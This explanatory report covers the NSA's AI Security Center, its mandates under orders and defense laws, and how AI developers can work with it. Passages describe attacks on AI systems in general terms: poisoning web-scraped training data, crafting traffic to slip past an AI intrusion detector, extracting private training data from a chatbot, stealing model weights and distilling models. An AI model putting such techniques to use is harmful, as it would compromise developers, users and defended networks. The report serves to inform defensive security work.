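# The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center and its work with AI developers

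## What is the NSA's AI security center?

The Artificial Intelligence Security Center (AISC) is an office of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and makes and breaks codes. Its staff look for weaknesses in AI systems, study how foreign states attack or misuse them, and work with companies and other government bodies to protect them. The NSA set up the center in September 2023 inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center (CCC), which works with private companies on cyber defense. In October 2026 the center began to appear under a new name, the Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC), after President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence".

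### The NSA's two missions

The NSA describes its work as two missions, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. In signals intelligence, its staff collect foreign communications and electronic signals and report what they find to policymakers and the armed forces. In cybersecurity, the agency defends national security systems, the Defense Department and the defense industrial base, according to its yearly cybersecurity review (NSA, 2023).

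National security systems are government networks that hold classified information or that military and intelligence work depends on. More than 50 departments and agencies own or operate them. The NSA director has authority over their security as "National Manager". The defense industrial base is the group of companies that design, build and maintain what the US military uses. More than 70% of these companies are small businesses, and the NSA warns that foreign states often start targeting a company once it signs a defense contract.

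The two missions overlap in defending companies. NSA analysts who watch foreign hackers abroad may know which tools the hackers use and whom they target. But the analysts cannot follow them into American networks, because the law bars the NSA from accessing such networks, according to The Star's *NSA opens arms to private sector in hopes of curbing hacks* (2021). The companies that own or guard those networks can see what happens there, but they usually lack the intelligence to tell who is behind it. So the NSA needs companies to share what they see, and has to offer them something in return.

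In 2016 the NSA abolished its separate defensive branch, the Information Assurance Directorate, and merged offense and defense. It partly reversed that decision by creating a Cybersecurity Directorate, which began work in October 2019. In *FAQ*, Pittore (2019) wrote for the NSA that the new body "unifies NSA's foreign intelligence and cyber defense missions". Officials told reporters that it did more than revive the old branch, since its defenders would get better access to intelligence as the agency collected it (Bloomberg News, *Normally Hush-Hush NSA Opens Doors of New Cyber Directorate*). Anne Neuberger, the directorate's first head, also gave a reason for openness that was largely unrelated to hackers. After Edward Snowden disclosed the agency's surveillance programs in 2013, she concluded that the public does not trust a black box.

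Neuberger also had the idea for the CCC, according to CyberScoop's *‘No guns, no guards, no gates.’* The NSA opened the center's building in late 2020 in a business park outside the agency's fence (NSA, 2021). About three quarters of its 36,000 square feet is unclassified space, and CBS News noted that, unlike other NSA buildings, it had Wi-Fi and plenty of windows. The location makes it relatively easy for outside researchers to come in for meetings. Before the building opened, CCC staff had already helped find a critical flaw in Microsoft Windows 10, which the NSA made public in January 2020. The CCC had more than 250 partner organizations in 2022 and more than 750 a year later. When the NSA took up AI security, companies were already used to dealing with it there.

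### The founding in 2023

Gen. Paul Nakasone, then head of both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, announced the center on 28 September 2023 at the National Press Club in Washington. The NSA and Cyber Command had recently finished separate reviews of how they would use AI. Matishak reported in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* that one finding was a "clear need" to focus on AI security. SecurityWeek's *National Security Agency is Starting an Artificial Intelligence Security Center* says more specifically that an NSA study had identified the protection of AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. Neither report gives the study's title or the evidence behind the finding, so it is hard to tell whether the NSA was reacting to attacks it had seen or to ones it expected. Nakasone's remarks suggest the latter, since he said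 the agency anticipated that adversaries "will begin to explore and exploit vulnerabilities" in American and allied AI systems.

The NSA created the center in response to generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Three NSA authors, Tahira Mammen, Bradford Kline and Benjamin Wall, explain the timing in an article about the center in *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the agency's technical journal, The Next Wave. They write that machine learning had been used for decades, in fraud detection for example, but that the center was prompted by the arrival of very large models from commercial developers, who had access to enormous amounts of data and computing power. This put the NSA in an unusual position, because much of the technology it wanted to secure was on private companies' networks, which it could not enter.

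Early accounts differ on how much the new center took over. Clark (2023), in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, wrote that it would "oversee the development and integration" of AI in national security systems. Matishak wrote that the NSA was consolidating its various AI efforts. Nakasone's letter in the NSA review describes a narrower change, bringing together the agency's "AI security related activities". His wording is the better guide, and it does not cover the NSA's use of AI for its own intelligence work. In his press club speech, he did not say who would lead the center or how large it might become, and reports of the speech do not list the activities it absorbed.

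In MeriTalk's *NSA Launching New AI Security Center*, he says the job should fall to the NSA because of its expertise, its knowledge of threats, its authority over national security systems and its work with the defense industrial base. He added that the center would help industry "understand the threats against their intellectual property". That promise is broader than the rest, because a company can own valuable AI without supplying the military.

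About a year into its work, the center had a staff of AI researchers, data scientists, network specialists, and threat and vulnerability analysts. According to The Next Wave, some came from the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate and others from its Research Directorate, with help from national laboratories and university-affiliated research centers.

### What there is to steal or sabotage

The companies with the most to lose are the frontier developers, meaning those that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their most valuable possession is usually a model's weights. These are the numbers that a model learns in training, hundreds of billions of them or even trillions in the largest language models. Training takes a vast amount of data and a great many specialized chips working in parallel. Copying the finished weights takes neither. Whoever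 has a copy, and enough hardware to run it, has the model, and can use it where the developer sees nothing and cannot cut off access. (Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. With such open-weight models there is no secret file to take, though sabotage remains possible.)

The training data are also worth stealing, because they cost money to collect and clean and may contain private material. The training code shows how the developer trained the model. In the long run, this may be worth more to a rival state than the weights, because the methods could help it build its next model, while stolen weights give it only one model that will become outdated. An intruder in the servers that answer customers' questions could read what customers type or tamper with a system that other organizations rely on.

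A saboteur needs enough access to alter a company's systems, for example by adding false records to the training data or changing a line of code, whereas a thief needs to get something out, often a very large file. Sabotage can be hard to notice because a model with a small flaw may behave normally in almost every test.

Nakasone described both dangers in his speech. He said adversaries had stolen American intellectual property for decades and would now "seek to co-opt our advances in AI and corrupt our application of it". He singled out Beijing. Stealing a model has an economic motive, since a state that copies one saves the cost of developing it, and a military motive, since an attacker can practice on the copy. Mammen, Kline and Wall illustrate the military motive in The Next Wave with an invented case set in 2027, in which a military base guards its internet connection with a firewall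 that uses AI to spot intruders. A foreign hacking group obtains a copy of the system, learns how well it detects intrusions, and starts designing traffic to get past it.

The worry Nakasone expressed has continued under a later administration. In a June 2026 executive order, Trump made it US policy to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries" (Federal Register, 2026).

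### How the center defines AI security

Nakasone defined AI security at the launch as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing", and the center has kept that definition. The article in The Next Wave has material that illustrates each of the three.

Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from so that it learns something false. Developers of language models gather much of their training text from the public internet. An attacker who wants a future model to be mistaken about a topic can post many inconspicuous pages with the same false content and wait for developers to collect them. This takes some effort, because accurate text on the same topic weakens the effect of a few errors. In joint guidance on this problem, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) stresses that the accuracy of an AI system's results depends on the security of its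 data.

In the invented case, the firewall should raise an alarm but lets the intruder through. The attackers fool it without breaking into it, by sending traffic that looks harmless and is only slightly odd. The authors call the system's routine retraining both its power and its weakness, presumably because a detector that keeps learning from traffic can come to accept odd traffic as normal. The NSA uses the term "adversarial machine learning" for attacks that exploit the way AI systems work, and advises organizations to consider them alongside ordinary cyber threats.

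Language models can reveal the wrong thing because they retain some of their training data. Suppose a defense contractor trains a chatbot on its internal engineering reports so that employees can look things up quickly. A user with no right to see a certain report might get the chatbot to accurately reveal its contents by asking the right questions.

Read plainly, the definition's three verbs don't cover the theft of model weights. A stolen model can run on someone else's computers without having learned, done or revealed anything wrong. Nakasone addressed theft separately, saying that the US must "also ensure" that foreign actors cannot steal its AI capabilities. This requirement may matter more to a frontier developer than the definition does.

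The center also deals with threats that come from AI. A language model that helps a programmer find flaws in software can also help an attacker find them or write malicious code. Mammen and her co-authors consider the ability to find flaws useful for defense too, and write that the center plans to use language models to search for vulnerabilities itself.

### The new name

The name change comes from a White House executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which is number 14434 according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*. The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Trump's reason was that the technology is "not artificial.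 It's very powerful", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.

Trump's order gives the new term "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. A bank's fraud detector can meet that definition. Researchers, however, generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses human beings at nearly everything. The president's science adviser has 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new definition to the president, and Congress would have to enact it before it could replace the one in the statute.

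Agencies do not have to change historical documents, so the center's earlier publications can keep the name AISC. The order does not mention the NSA or give the center any new power. The Pentagon's AI office changed its name under the same order, and ExecutiveGov reported that the office's programs, open solicitations and partnerships would continue as before.

The center's web page gives a similar account, with some differences in detail. In the older copy, the NSA warned that AI "opens a large and volatile attack surface", meaning many places where an attacker might get in, and said the center's goal was to defend "the Nation's AI" together with industry, universities and other government bodies. Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* reproduces the agency's 2024 list of the center's purposes, which were to find and counter AI vulnerabilities, build partnerships,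 promote good security practice and keep the NSA ahead of adversaries' methods. The newer copy, under the name SISC, still places the center inside the CCC and uses Nakasone's definition. It is more exact about what needs protection, listing training data, software frameworks, models and their abilities.

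## What has the center been told to do, and by whom?

The center takes instructions from the NSA's leadership, the president and Congress, and those instructions differ on whom it should protect. The NSA's description of the center covers government systems and military suppliers. Congress in December 2025 and President Trump in June 2026 also assigned it work on protecting advanced AI more generally. None of these instructions lets the center order a private company to do anything.

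### The center's own description

The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page lists three "tenets": countering AI vulnerabilities, building partnerships and promoting good security practice. These match most of the purposes the agency gave in 2024. The tenets have no deadlines, and the NSA can change them at any time.

The NSA's page gives the center's scope as promoting secure AI "within U.S. National Security Systems and the Defense Industrial Base". Gen. Nakasone named the same two beneficiaries when he announced the center, according to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*.

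Both terms are fairly narrow. Under the legal definition of a national security system, as summarized in a House Republican Policy Committee briefing (2026), the federal government or someone acting on its behalf must operate the system. The system must also involve intelligence work, codes for national security, the command of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. The servers on which a company trains a commercial model do not meet the first condition, because the company runs them for itself. The company is also not part of the defense industrial base unless it supplies the military.

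A frontier developer that sells a chatbot to consumers and businesses and has no defense work falls outside the center's scope as written, even though a foreign intelligence service may badly want its model weights. If the developer starts selling models to the Pentagon, it becomes a military supplier and falls within that scope. A copy of its model on a classified network would then be part of a national security system, but its own research servers would not.

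The NSA's wider goal of defending the whole nation's AI would include a developer that does no defense work, but the agency does not explain how that goal fits the narrow scope.

### The memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024, President Joe Biden assigned the center two tasks by name in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). Such a memorandum binds government agencies but not companies, and a later president can withdraw it.

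For the first task, Biden gave the NSA, acting through the center, 120 days to develop the capability for "rapid systematic classified testing" of AI models. The tests had to measure how well a model could detect, generate or worsen offensive cyber threats, and how much it could speed up hacking operations if someone misused it. The deadline was 21 February 2025, a month after Trump took office.

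Biden made the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body now called CAISI, the main point of contact for developers and put it in charge of voluntary unclassified testing. The center's classified tests were meant to complement that work. Biden did not tell the center to test any particular model, and developers did not have to submit one. Any agency that tested a model had to give the institute its results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would be the main channel for telling the developer. A developer could therefore learn of a problem the center had found without dealing much with the center.

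The second task was to publish unclassified guidance with the Defense Department, CISA and the FBI. Biden wanted it to cover known AI vulnerabilities and threats, ways to avoid, detect and reduce them during training and deployment, and the integration of AI into other software. He set no deadline and added the words "where appropriate", which left the agencies considerable discretion. The center had already published such guidance in April 2024.

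Other parts of the memorandum concerned the NSA without mentioning the center. For example, Biden told the NSA director, as National Manager, to issue within 150 days minimum cybersecurity guidance or direction for AI used in national security systems. Agencies had to include it in their own AI rules. It was stronger than the center's public advice but applied only to the government's systems.

Biden's memorandum also defined AI security as practices to protect training data, models, abilities and lifecycles from attacks, thefts and damage. Nakasone's definition did not cover theft. The center's page now has nearly the same wording as the memorandum, next to Nakasone's definition.

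Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25, along with its "associated guidance", in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The phrase probably refers to the rules for the government's own use of AI that accompanied NSM-25, rather than the security advice that the center had published with other agencies.

The center therefore no longer has a presidential order directing it by name to prepare classified tests of offensive cyber capability. It did not necessarily have to stop any testing it had begun, because the NSA director can assign it whatever functions he considers appropriate. A few days before withdrawing NSM-25, Trump had also used Executive Order 14409 to give the director a role in judging the cyber capabilities of frontier models.

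### What Congress has enacted

Congress first wrote the center into law in December 2024, in section 6504 of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). The act sets rules and spending limits for the intelligence agencies, and Congress passed it as part of the yearly defense act. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, includes the section's text in its entry *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*.

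Congress gave the NSA director 90 days to establish the center inside the CCC. The center had already existed for more than a year, so in practice the law made it harder to abolish. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, says this gave the center "statutory footing". The director may not close it before December 2027, three years after the act became law. At least six months before closing it, he must send the congressional intelligence committees a report with his reasons, including how effective the center has been.

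The act gave the center these functions:

- developing guidance to prevent or reduce "counter-artificial intelligence" techniques
- promoting secure adoption of AI among managers of national security systems and in the defense industrial base
- any other functions that the director considers appropriate.

Congress defined counter-artificial intelligence as techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or learning how to manipulate it, in order to undermine the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or an adjacent one. The definition fits well when an attacker sends thousands of test messages to a spam filter to learn what gets through. It fits less well when an employee takes a bribe to copy a file of model weights, because he does not need to study how the model behaves.

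The limit to national security systems and the defense industrial base applies only to promoting secure adoption. Congress did not limit the guidance this way, and it let the director add functions. So the center may help a frontier developer that does no defense work, although Congress did not tell it to in this act.

A year later, section 6601 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gave the center a new function, developing guidance to defend AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The act became law on 18 December 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025).

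Congress was fairly specific about the contents. The director must identify weaknesses in advanced AI technologies, focusing on the problems peculiar to protecting them from theft or sabotage by states. He must also work out which parts of the supply chain or of a model's development would help a hostile state make progress if it gained access to them. For a frontier developer, that could mean deciding whether its training code needs as much protection as its finished weights. Lastly, he must identify strategies for protecting AI against state hackers and for detecting, responding to and recovering from their attacks.

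The director may work with willing companies and researchers on the guidance and may provide them with computing resources. Because Congress did not limit this work to military suppliers, section 6601 is the more useful of the two laws for a frontier developer without defense work.

The director must publish the guidance, but Congress set no date. He can choose who receives it and whether to classify it, so a classified document for a few companies could meet the requirement, and the public might never see it. Developers do not have to follow the guidance.

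Binding security rules are more likely to reach developers through defense contracts. Elsewhere in the same act, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the department's AI, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). Lawfare notes that the resulting standards will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. Congress also gave the Secretary 180 days to develop a cybersecurity policy for AI and asked for a report on threats by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

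### The playbook and other proposals

The idea of an "AI security playbook" comes from a bill that four House members, two from each party, introduced on 11 June 2025. The U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) would have the NSA director, acting through the center "or successor office", develop strategies to secure AI technologies. The House referred the bill to its intelligence committee. AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, which has the text as of January 2026, lists the bill as proposed and not enacted.

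Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version in November 2025. FedScoop, which covers government technology, reported that it would have the center write a playbook on vulnerabilities, foreign threats and security strategies. The U.S. Congress' *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) uses the word "guidance" instead, as Congress did in section 6601 a few weeks later. The defense act thus contains much of what the sponsors wanted, although it does not require a "playbook" by name.

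There is no clear public sign that the center has produced either a playbook or the guidance on theft. Trump did not refer to a finished document in his June 2026 memorandum, and neither did the senators who drafted new tasks for the center that year. These omissions are weak evidence that neither document exists, since the director may classify the guidance and distribute it privately.

The Senate has also tried to give the center a research test-bed, a secure facility where outside researchers could study AI systems. The Secure AI Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced in May 2024, would have created a center at the NSA with such a facility, but it did not become law. The Senate's first draft of the fiscal 2025 intelligence act also included a test-bed where qualified researchers could access companies' proprietary models, according to AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization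 Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024). Congress left the test-bed out of the final text, section 6504.

The following year's Senate bill had a section on "additional functions and requirements" for the center, according to Congress.wiki. The enacted law has no section with that title, but one reappears in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee reported on 20 May 2026.

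According to the bill text from the U.S. Congress, the senators now want the center to offer the test-bed to company and university researchers at a subsidized price. With a vendor's consent, the researchers could test its model there before release. The NSA could restrict what they published only to protect classified information or proprietary details of the model. The director would share advice with vendors on threats to their models and on how foreign actors might use the models for hacking, weapons design or surveillance. Vendors would not have to follow the advice.

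The section would instruct the director to draw on resources provided under Executive Order 14110, a Biden order that Trump revoked in January 2025, so the drafters may have reused older wording. If the section became law unchanged, the center might have to find much of the computing power elsewhere.

The House intelligence committee has approved its own fiscal 2027 bill, which would "codify and expand" the center, according to ExecutiveGov. Congress already codified the center in 2024, so only the expansion would be new. The Senate's bill had left committee and was on the full Senate's calendar by 5 August 2026, the date of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The test-bed was therefore still a proposal then.

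### The memorandum of June 2026

Trump issued NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, according to the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Most of it concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies can adopt AI faster. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), emphasizes getting advanced models from several vendors into use. EPIC objected that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. That criticism concerns the government's own use of AI and does not directly address the center's help for developers.

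The center appears in one paragraph. Trump told the NSA director, acting "through the AI Security Center", to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" that would help secure the country's most advanced AI. He gave the same instruction to the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), the Secretary of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. They had 120 days, until 3 October 2026.

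Trump specifically mentioned "malicious distillation attacks". In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. A rival can do this by asking a company's public service large numbers of questions and collecting the replies. Ordinary network defenses may not stop this, because the rival doesn't need to break into the company's network or obtain the model's weights.

According to the memorandum, the partnerships may include:

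- sharing threat intelligence
- joint red-team exercises, in which testers play the part of attackers
- help with vetting personnel
- joint security research that companies cannot undertake alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centers
- technical support similar to what defense industrial base partners receive.

The last item suggests that Trump had in mind companies outside the defense industrial base, since those inside it can already get such support. This is the clearest presidential instruction for the center to work with frontier developers whether or not they supply the military. DiMolfetta (2026) also noticed the change in emphasis, reporting in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* a call for deeper partnerships with AI companies and for guarding frontier models and the data centers that run them.

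The agencies must seek partnerships, but everything on the list is optional and no company has to take part. Trump made the work subject to available funds. He did not ask for a public account of the partnerships, so the public will not necessarily know after the deadline who joined or what help they received. He also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain further tasks for the center.

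The memorandum could also complicate relations with some developers. In it, Trump told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of these policies is that no company should be able to switch off an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year for needs such as testing or sharing threat intelligence, so a developer in a dispute with the Pentagon might still exchange information with the NSA. A developer that worked with the center without a contract would probably not need a waiver.

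In the memorandum, Trump gave the NSA director several other tasks without mentioning the center. The director and other officials had 120 days to develop a strategy and baseline security practices for AI in the national security agencies, and to submit standard methods for testing that AI. The center's staff may well contribute to this work.

### The reorganization of 2026

In September 2026, current and former officials described a plan for the NSA's largest internal reorganization in at least a decade, according to Prensa Libre's *NSA prepara su mayor reestructuración interna en al menos una década*. Gen. Joshua Rudd, the agency's director since March, wants five new organizations, for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. Each would have a "mission director" with, in effect, the powers of an NSA deputy director.

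The officials expected the new mission directors to propose designs by the end of September, changes to begin in mid-October, and the new structure to be fully working by mid-January 2027. It was unclear whether the five organizations would replace existing divisions or be added above them. One former official said Rudd had admitted that the agency did not know how it would carry out the plan and would make quick, reversible decisions. The officials spoke anonymously and the NSA did not respond to a request for comment, so the details are uncertain. The same former official said the NSA's previous large reorganization, which began in 2016 with a two-year timetable, is still unfinished.

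The report does not mention the center. The center's subject would suit the AI organization, but its defensive work and its place in the CCC point to the cybersecurity one. The choice could affect its priorities. In the AI organization, it might share a director with the people who bring commercial models into the NSA, whereas a move to the cybersecurity organization would leave it closer to the staff who already help companies defend their networks.

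Congress has limited Rudd's choices. It told the NSA to establish the center within the CCC, and he cannot lawfully close the center before December 2027. He could place the whole CCC, including the center, under one of the new directors. Moving the center out of the CCC on its own would be hard to reconcile with the statute.

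## How does an AI developer work with the center?

The center is part of the CCC, so a developer would most likely work with it through one of the CCC's two main programs for companies. In one, the NSA gives military suppliers free security services. In the other, its analysts trade threat intelligence with large technology and security companies. Neither program is specifically for AI developers, and whether a developer qualifies depends largely on its other business.

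### Free services for military suppliers

Any company with a Pentagon contract or subcontract, or with access to the department's non-public information, can use the free services, according to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*. A frontier developer that sells a model to the armed forces therefore qualifies. To enroll, a company applies on the CCC's website, confirms that it is eligible and signs a "DIB Framework agreement" (DIB stands for defense industrial base). In a testimonial in NSA's leaflet *DIB Services* (2024), a company says it set up its firewall for the services within fifteen minutes. The leaflet is advertising, and a frontier developer with a large and unusual network would probably need longer.

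The company can then choose among four services:

- Protective DNS checks the web addresses that employees' computers try to reach and blocks those known to be malicious.
- Attack surface management gives the company a list of its systems that are visible from the internet, with the flaws an attacker might use.
- Continuous autonomous penetration testing uses software to attack the company's internal network, after which the company gets advice on fixing what the software found.
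- Threat intelligence collaboration gives the company non-public reports on threats to military suppliers and a chance to discuss them with the NSA.

Protective DNS handles 70 million lookups a day and has blocked billions of malicious ones, according to the NSA's provider. Some of the blocked lookups came from ransomware gangs and others from state hackers, so the total includes more than foreign espionage.

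Companies can buy similar services commercially, but the NSA adds its own indicators, which are traces such as a web domain, a network address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. The NSA derives some of them from signals intelligence, and they are not public.

For an AI developer, the services are most useful against outside hackers. A penetration test might reveal, for example, that someone who controls an office laptop can reach the servers that hold model weights. The services would do less to stop an employee with legitimate access from copying the weights, and almost nothing to stop a rival from distilling a model through the developer's public service.

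### Two-way partnerships

The CCC's other program is for "major IT and cybersecurity companies", according to the NSA's *Collaborative Partnerships*. The NSA chooses companies that can protect many others. If it tells a bank about a malicious domain, the bank can block it on its own network, but a company whose security software runs on millions of computers can block it for all its customers. The agency writes that it and its partners have strengthened "billions of endpoints" (devices such as laptops and phones) in this way.

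The NSA lists eight types of partner:

- cloud service providers
- content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their users
- makers of software that protects individual devices
- companies that investigate break-ins
- internet service providers
- network security companies
- companies that secure industrial equipment
- threat intelligence companies.

AI developers are not among the eight types of partner the NSA lists, although it says its partnerships are not limited to these. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would fit even if they did not develop AI, because they sell cloud services. A company that only develops models does not clearly fit any of the eight types, but it could still cite Trump's June 2026 call for partnerships with AI companies.

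An AI developer may also benefit without being a partner. For example, if it trains its models on servers rented from a cloud provider, and the provider gets threat indicators from the NSA, the provider can use them to defend those servers. The developer may never learn that the NSA supplied them.

A company that wants to become a partner contacts the CCC, which vets it. The two then sign a non-disclosure agreement that protects the privacy of both. After that, their analysts can exchange indicators and talk directly. Morgan Adamski, the CCC's first head, told CyberScoop that quick, informal exchanges between NSA staff and outside researchers can be enormously useful.

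Most of this work is unclassified. In FCW's *Proactive partnerships to protect critical systems* (2021), Adamski said that the NSA created the CCC expressly to work with companies in an unclassified environment. Engineers without a security clearance can therefore take part, which makes the program practical for AI companies. But signing a non-disclosure agreement does not give them a clearance, and the NSA has to leave out of what it shares anything that would reveal its secrets.

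The NSA's legal powers also limit its help largely to national security systems and contractors, according to SC Magazine's *NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center marks a shift in spy agency's public profile*. Working with a cloud provider is fairly easy to justify because the government and its suppliers use the provider's services. Working with a developer that has no government customers is harder to justify. Section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 defense act helps justify that work because it is not limited to military suppliers.

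The CCC grew from fewer than 10 partners to more than 100 in its first year, which ended in late 2021, according to HSToday. By 2023 it had more than 750. These figures cover the whole CCC and may count a small machine shop that uses only the DNS filter the same way as a cloud provider whose analysts talk to the NSA every week. They are therefore a poor guide to how many companies exchange intelligence in both directions, or how many develop AI.

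### A hypothetical warning

The following invented case shows how a warning might pass from the NSA to an AI laboratory and back, and where it could be delayed or lose detail.

Suppose a foreign state's hackers are preparing to steal an American laboratory's model weights. NSA analysts intercept messages in which the hackers discuss a web domain that imitates the laboratory's login page and a rented server that will receive the stolen files. The first delay can occur while the analysts find these messages among many others, translate them and work out which company the hackers mean. Identifying the company could take weeks if the hackers use a nickname for it.

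The analysts write a classified report. Before the NSA can warn the laboratory over an unclassified channel, someone has to prepare a version that leaves out sources and methods, meaning anything that could reveal how the agency obtained the information. This can be difficult even when the warning is a single domain name. If only four hackers know about the domain and the laboratory blocks it, the hackers may guess that someone is reading their messages and move to a channel the NSA cannot read.

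The officials responsible for the source may therefore want to withhold the domain until the hackers have used it or a security company has found it independently. They may instead approve a vaguer warning that state hackers are interested in AI companies and use fake login pages, but the laboratory presumably knows that already and can do very little with it. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, took the opposite view, telling CyberScoop that it does nobody any good if the agency knows something and does not act.

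Say the officials release the domain and the server's address but withhold the group's name and its interest in the weights. What happens next depends on the laboratory's relationship with the NSA:

- If the laboratory is a military supplier that uses Protective DNS, the NSA can have the domain blocked. Employees then cannot reach the fake page, even if nobody at the laboratory reads the warning.
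- If it is a two-way partner, an NSA analyst can call someone on its security team, who can ask questions.
- If it has no agreement, the NSA would probably pass the warning through the FBI or CISA. This adds another office, and the laboratory's staff may need time to confirm that the caller is genuine.

The security team searches the laboratory's logs for the domain and the address. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days and the hackers got in 40 days ago, the team finds nothing and may wrongly conclude that the network is clean. Because the NSA withheld the hackers' purpose, the team may also start with the email system and reach the servers that hold the weights much later.

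Suppose the team finds that an engineer's laptop connected to the fake page nine days ago. The team disables her account, checks which files someone opened with it, and discovers an unfamiliar program on the laptop. The team can now give the NSA the program's fingerprint and the address of a second server the program contacted. The NSA could not lawfully have collected this evidence itself. Its analysts can use the new address to look abroad for the hackers' other servers and warn other companies.

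The laboratory does not have to reply, and any reply may be late or lack detail. Its lawyers may want to check its customer contracts first, and its managers may worry that news of the break-in will leak. If the laboratory says only that it has dealt with the problem, the NSA does not learn about the second server.

### Known ties with AI developers

There is little public evidence that named developers share threat intelligence with the center. Partners sign non-disclosure agreements, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that a partnership does not exist.

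The NSA's leaders have described what they want from the center without identifying its partners. In *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*, Clark reports on remarks that Gen. Timothy Haugh, who succeeded Nakasone, made at a conference in September 2024. Haugh said the center could help protect intellectual property and defend models "to ensure that they're being used properly". Both aims matter to frontier developers, but Haugh did not name any in the remarks Clark reported.

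There is firm evidence that the CCC has worked on Microsoft's products. Besides the Windows 10 flaw of January 2020, the CCC's work led to the public disclosure of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, according to CyberScoop. This work involved ordinary software and took place before the AI Security Center existed. It suggests that Microsoft and the NSA can exchange information quickly when they need to, but not that they do so about Microsoft's AI models.

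OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a different agency, the Commerce Department's CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI took part voluntarily. The case makes it plausible that a frontier developer would accept similar help from the NSA, but it concerned flaws in a product rather than intelligence about foreign hackers.

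Anthropic has stressed the need for continued cooperation between governments and technology companies, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. "Continued" implies that some cooperation already exists, though not necessarily with the center. In the same report, Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied security at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that AI companies would benefit from access to classified threat assessments. Her remark suggests that they do not get enough of these assessments now, though they may get some.

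The evidence that Google works with the center is mostly indirect. Google is a cloud provider, which is one of the NSA's partner types, and in December 2026 it joined other companies in publicly supporting the agency's advice on encryption. Neither fact shows that it regularly exchanges threat intelligence with the center. The evidence is weaker still for Meta, which is not mainly a cloud or security company and was not among the eight companies that issued the December statement.

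The NSA also warns developers publicly, which requires no agreement. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory about Chinese AI companies that were distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The best evidence of distillation is usually a developer's own records of who asked its model what, so the agencies probably had help from at least one developer. This inference does not identify the developer or show that the center was involved.

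Two months after Trump's October 2026 deadline for partnerships with AI companies, the NSA and two other government bodies claimed an "unprecedented level of partnership and collaboration" with leading AI companies. They credited this to the administration as a whole, so it is unclear how much the center contributed.

### The cryptography disclosures of late 2026

In the clearest public example of AI companies giving the NSA sensitive information, several companies told the government in late 2026 that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography in use. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The government has not publicly said which NSA office handled the disclosures, and the agency's codemakers and codebreakers may have done most of the work.

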